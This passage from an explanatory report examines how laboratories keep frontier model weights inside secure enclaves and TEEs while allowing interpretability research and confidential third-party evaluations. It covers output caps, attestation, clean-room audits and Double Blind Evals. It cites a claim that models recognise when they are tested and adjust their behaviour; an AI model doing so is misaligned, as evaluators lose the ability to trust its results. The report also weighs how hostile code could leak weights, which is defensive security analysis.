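| singular values of one matrix | 40 kB | directly from the weights | that a reviewed function ran | sum of squares | 2 minutes |
| adapter | 128 MB | training | that an approved training cycle ran | performance on the task | 4.7 days |

When results are small, such as scores and singular values, the cap protects the weights even if the graph was designed to leak them. For standard, medium-sized results such as logits, an approved graph provides most of the protection because it leaves the researcher few choices that a thief could exploit.

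Neither approving graphs nor capping output works for research that needs bulk results taken directly from weights or activations. An approved graph can compute the activations correctly and still give a thief enough data to solve for the weights. A cap low enough to prevent this also makes the research impossible.

### Keeping the next stage of analysis inside

The 20 TB of activations are only raw material for the autoencoder, so they don't have to leave the enclave at all. Thiergart and colleagues advise laboratories to place systems that need a lot of data inside the weight enclave and to extract only the necessary information. For the sparse autoencoder, this could work as follows:

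1. Trusted software runs the model on the researcher's texts and stores the activations in the enclave.
2. A reviewed program trains the autoencoder there.
3. For each of 1,000 patterns, the program finds the 20 places in the texts where the pattern is strongest.
4. The enclave returns the position and strength of each.

The researcher already has the texts, so a four-byte position is enough to find each passage. With one byte for the strength, the result is 1,000 × 20 × 5 bytes = 100 kB, a 200-millionth of the original request. The autoencoder also has to stay inside. If it has 100,000 patterns, it is about 4 GB and would take 148 days to send out.

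A hostile author could still fill the 100 kB summary with weights if the laboratory had not reviewed the analysis program. But the summary is now small enough for the cap to work, and a thief would need 200,000 such summaries to assemble the 20 GB copy.

Keeping the analysis next to the model also avoids the overhead of sending hidden states to users, which is partly why Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues designed NDIF this way.

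Security adds burdens that NDIF's users don't face. A change to the analysis program that takes a minute on an open model could take days under the draft standard's signing rule. The analysis also competes with other work for the enclave's chips and storage.

Debugging is harder too. The checks that NNsight originally made before a run used arrays without contents, so they could not detect mistakes that depend on actual values, such as a division by zero. On an open model, the researcher would print the array to find the mistake. In an enclave, even a detailed error message counts against the bit budget. Rehearsing on a small public model would catch many mistakes, but not those that occur only with the real weights.

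The loss of freedom to explore is harder to measure. A summary covers only what the researcher chose to ask beforehand. A researcher who receives only the 20 strongest passages for a pattern won't notice that it also responds, more weakly, to something unexpected. If the enclave keeps the activations, the researcher can look for this in a follow-up request without rerunning the model, but has to think of it first.

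### The clean-room demonstration of June 2026

Outside auditors face a similar problem when a laboratory won't give them its weights. In June 2026, McCann-Sayles and Verma described a possible solution, which they call a verifiable clean room, in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. They published it for Tinfoil, the vendor whose platform ran the demonstration.

The clean room is a trusted execution environment (TEE), in which hardware hides the memory even from the computer's operating system. The auditor supplies a dataset and the evaluation code, and the laboratory supplies the weights and the software that runs the model. Both agree on the calculation. The weights stay inside the TEE, and the auditor receives only the calculation's results.

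Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, designed the evaluation system. It gives auditors limited access to the model's internals:

- recording activations;
- changing activations to steer the model;
- studying which of the model's specialised parts handle each token;
- calculating how sensitive the output is to each part of the input.

Further controls restrict and monitor the data that leaves.

The demonstration used GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, on eight GPUs. According to SemiAnalysis, its developer had released it publicly in April under a permissive licence, so its weights were not secret. McCann-Sayles and Verma report the system's speed but no audit findings. The demonstration shows that such an evaluation can run in a TEE at an acceptable speed, but it did not test whether the controls would stop someone from extracting a secret model.

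Hardware protection made GLM-5.1 33% slower with the interpretability tool vllm-lens attached, compared with about 7% slower in ordinary use. vllm-lens copies activations with small pieces of Python code. To run this code, it has to switch off a feature that replays a recorded sequence of GPU instructions. The processor then sends the instructions one at a time over an encrypted connection, which is the step the protection slows most.

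These percentages leave out most of the slowdown. In other timings from the same post, a task took 0.445 seconds without protection or the tool and 2.168 seconds with both, almost five times as long. Most of the difference came from switching off the recorded instructions, so better interpretability software would help researchers more than faster encryption. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest switching off the recorded instructions only for the layers under study.

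### What attestation proves

Attestation gives outsiders a reason to trust a TEE. The hardware computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that only genuine hardware holds. Tinfoil's *Understanding Verifiability* explains that the company's client software compares this fingerprint with a published one before relying on the connection.

A match proves which code is running. Like task attestation and recomputation, it doesn't prove that the results are safe to release.

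*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), treats these two questions separately. Attestation shows that the expected program is running, while an audit of the source code has to show that the program doesn't leak the weights. Someone must also confirm that the running program matches the audited source, for example by having each party compile the source independently and compare the results.

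Their threat model is severe. The attacker may control every machine, network and storage system outside the TEE, and the model's owner, the user and the cloud provider do not trust each other. Confidentiality then depends on several assumptions:

- The hardware isolates its memory properly, and nobody has stolen its signing key.
- No supplier has planted a fault in the hardware or software.
- The encryption holds.
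- The program inside the TEE has no exploitable faults.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic envision a general program that rarely changes, even though it loads and runs many models, so a thorough audit is realistic. They exclude interpretability research and fine-tuning, where the code changes constantly. They also don't cover the security of connections between AI chips, which matters for any model too large for one chip.

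A graph enclave could fit this design if its fixed program consisted of the checker, compiler and runtime, and treated each graph as data. Outsiders could then verify which checker had approved a graph. If anyone found a fault in a checker, the laboratory would have to revoke that version's access to the decryption key immediately. Otherwise an attacker could run the faulty version to reach the weights, a risk that Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn about for outdated TEE programs in general.

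Researchers also dispute whether the hardware deserves this trust. Gloria Z writes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026) that it is unclear whether the security assumptions are acceptable. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the threat models for commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks, which an SL5 adversary might well attempt.

### A test with a proprietary model

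Google extended the idea to a model with secret weights. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how outside organisations tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on confidential questions. The model ran in a TEE on Google's cloud, and the questions stayed hidden from Google. Google DeepMind (2026) announced the project in August as the first of its kind for a proprietary frontier-class model.

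The design includes a rule much like the one for pure graphs. Each party normally reads the other's code before approving it, but a party may black out trade secrets in its own code. The blacked-out parts may call only approved functions that do not use the network, such as tensor addition. Trask and colleagues reason that code made entirely of such functions cannot send data out of the TEE. But the result can still carry data out, as it can with pure graphs, so it needs a separate limit.

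The general design releases only aggregate scores. In one of the tests, staff of AVERI, a non-profit evaluation organisation, decrypted the model's replies and graded them. This released more data than a score would, but text replies are still a poor way to steal weights.

The team could not apply the rule to all the code, because rewriting Gemini's proprietary parts with open-source functions would have been too much work. AVERI accepted this limitation. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation, so the evaluators had to trust Google more than they would under the intended design.

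Legal agreements and code review had become the bottleneck, rather than computing speed. *Attestable Audits* had reported in 2025 that its prototype cost 21.7 times as much as ordinary GPU inference, but Trask and colleagues put their system's overhead below 5%.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, would add two parts that matter more for leakage. A standard interface would give evaluators information about the model's internals without the raw weights, and a controlled exit would limit how much they could extract. The proposal treats the underlying TEE technology as ready for use, but the interface still has to be built and tested.

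### The dispute over cost

Researchers have good reasons to want free access to a model's internals. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built NNsight to support all 217 of PyTorch's basic tensor operations. Its users can read, edit and save any internal value with ordinary Python, according to PyPI's *nnsight* page. The tool in the clean-room demonstration is much more limited. It works only with the residual stream, the running total of activations that passes from layer to layer, according to its developers' introduction, *vLLM-Lens*.

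Safety evaluators add that tests based only on a model's replies are becoming less reliable. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. Evaluators looking for deception therefore need to see more than the replies. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends that security concerns not impede evaluations critical to safety, but also that evaluators receive only the access and data they need.

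Security planners first consider the damage from a theft, because no later restriction could undo it. Thiergart and colleagues therefore accept slower work inside the enclave and try to preserve speed outside it, where the wider network permits rapid experiments with code that humans have not fully reviewed. They also suggest that the protected model could send out high-level plans for experiments, which less capable models would carry out.

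Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the highest security levels to change how organisations operate, but they think protecting algorithmic insights conflicts with productivity more than protecting weights does. A laboratory can keep weights in one place, whereas insights are spread across conversations, documents and people's memories.

The two sides disagree more about what may leave the enclave than about computing inside it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* holds that secure infrastructure can allow deeper outside scrutiny with limited loss of security, but notes a gap between what is possible and what organisations have put in place. The published measurements cover computing time but not the hours researchers spend waiting for approval or working without a clear view of their data.

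A laboratory could reduce that burden by letting researchers explore freely on open or less sensitive models and move an experiment into the enclave once they know what to measure. This works well for methods that carry over from one model to another, but badly for studying abilities that appear only in the most capable models, because researchers have no substitute for those models.
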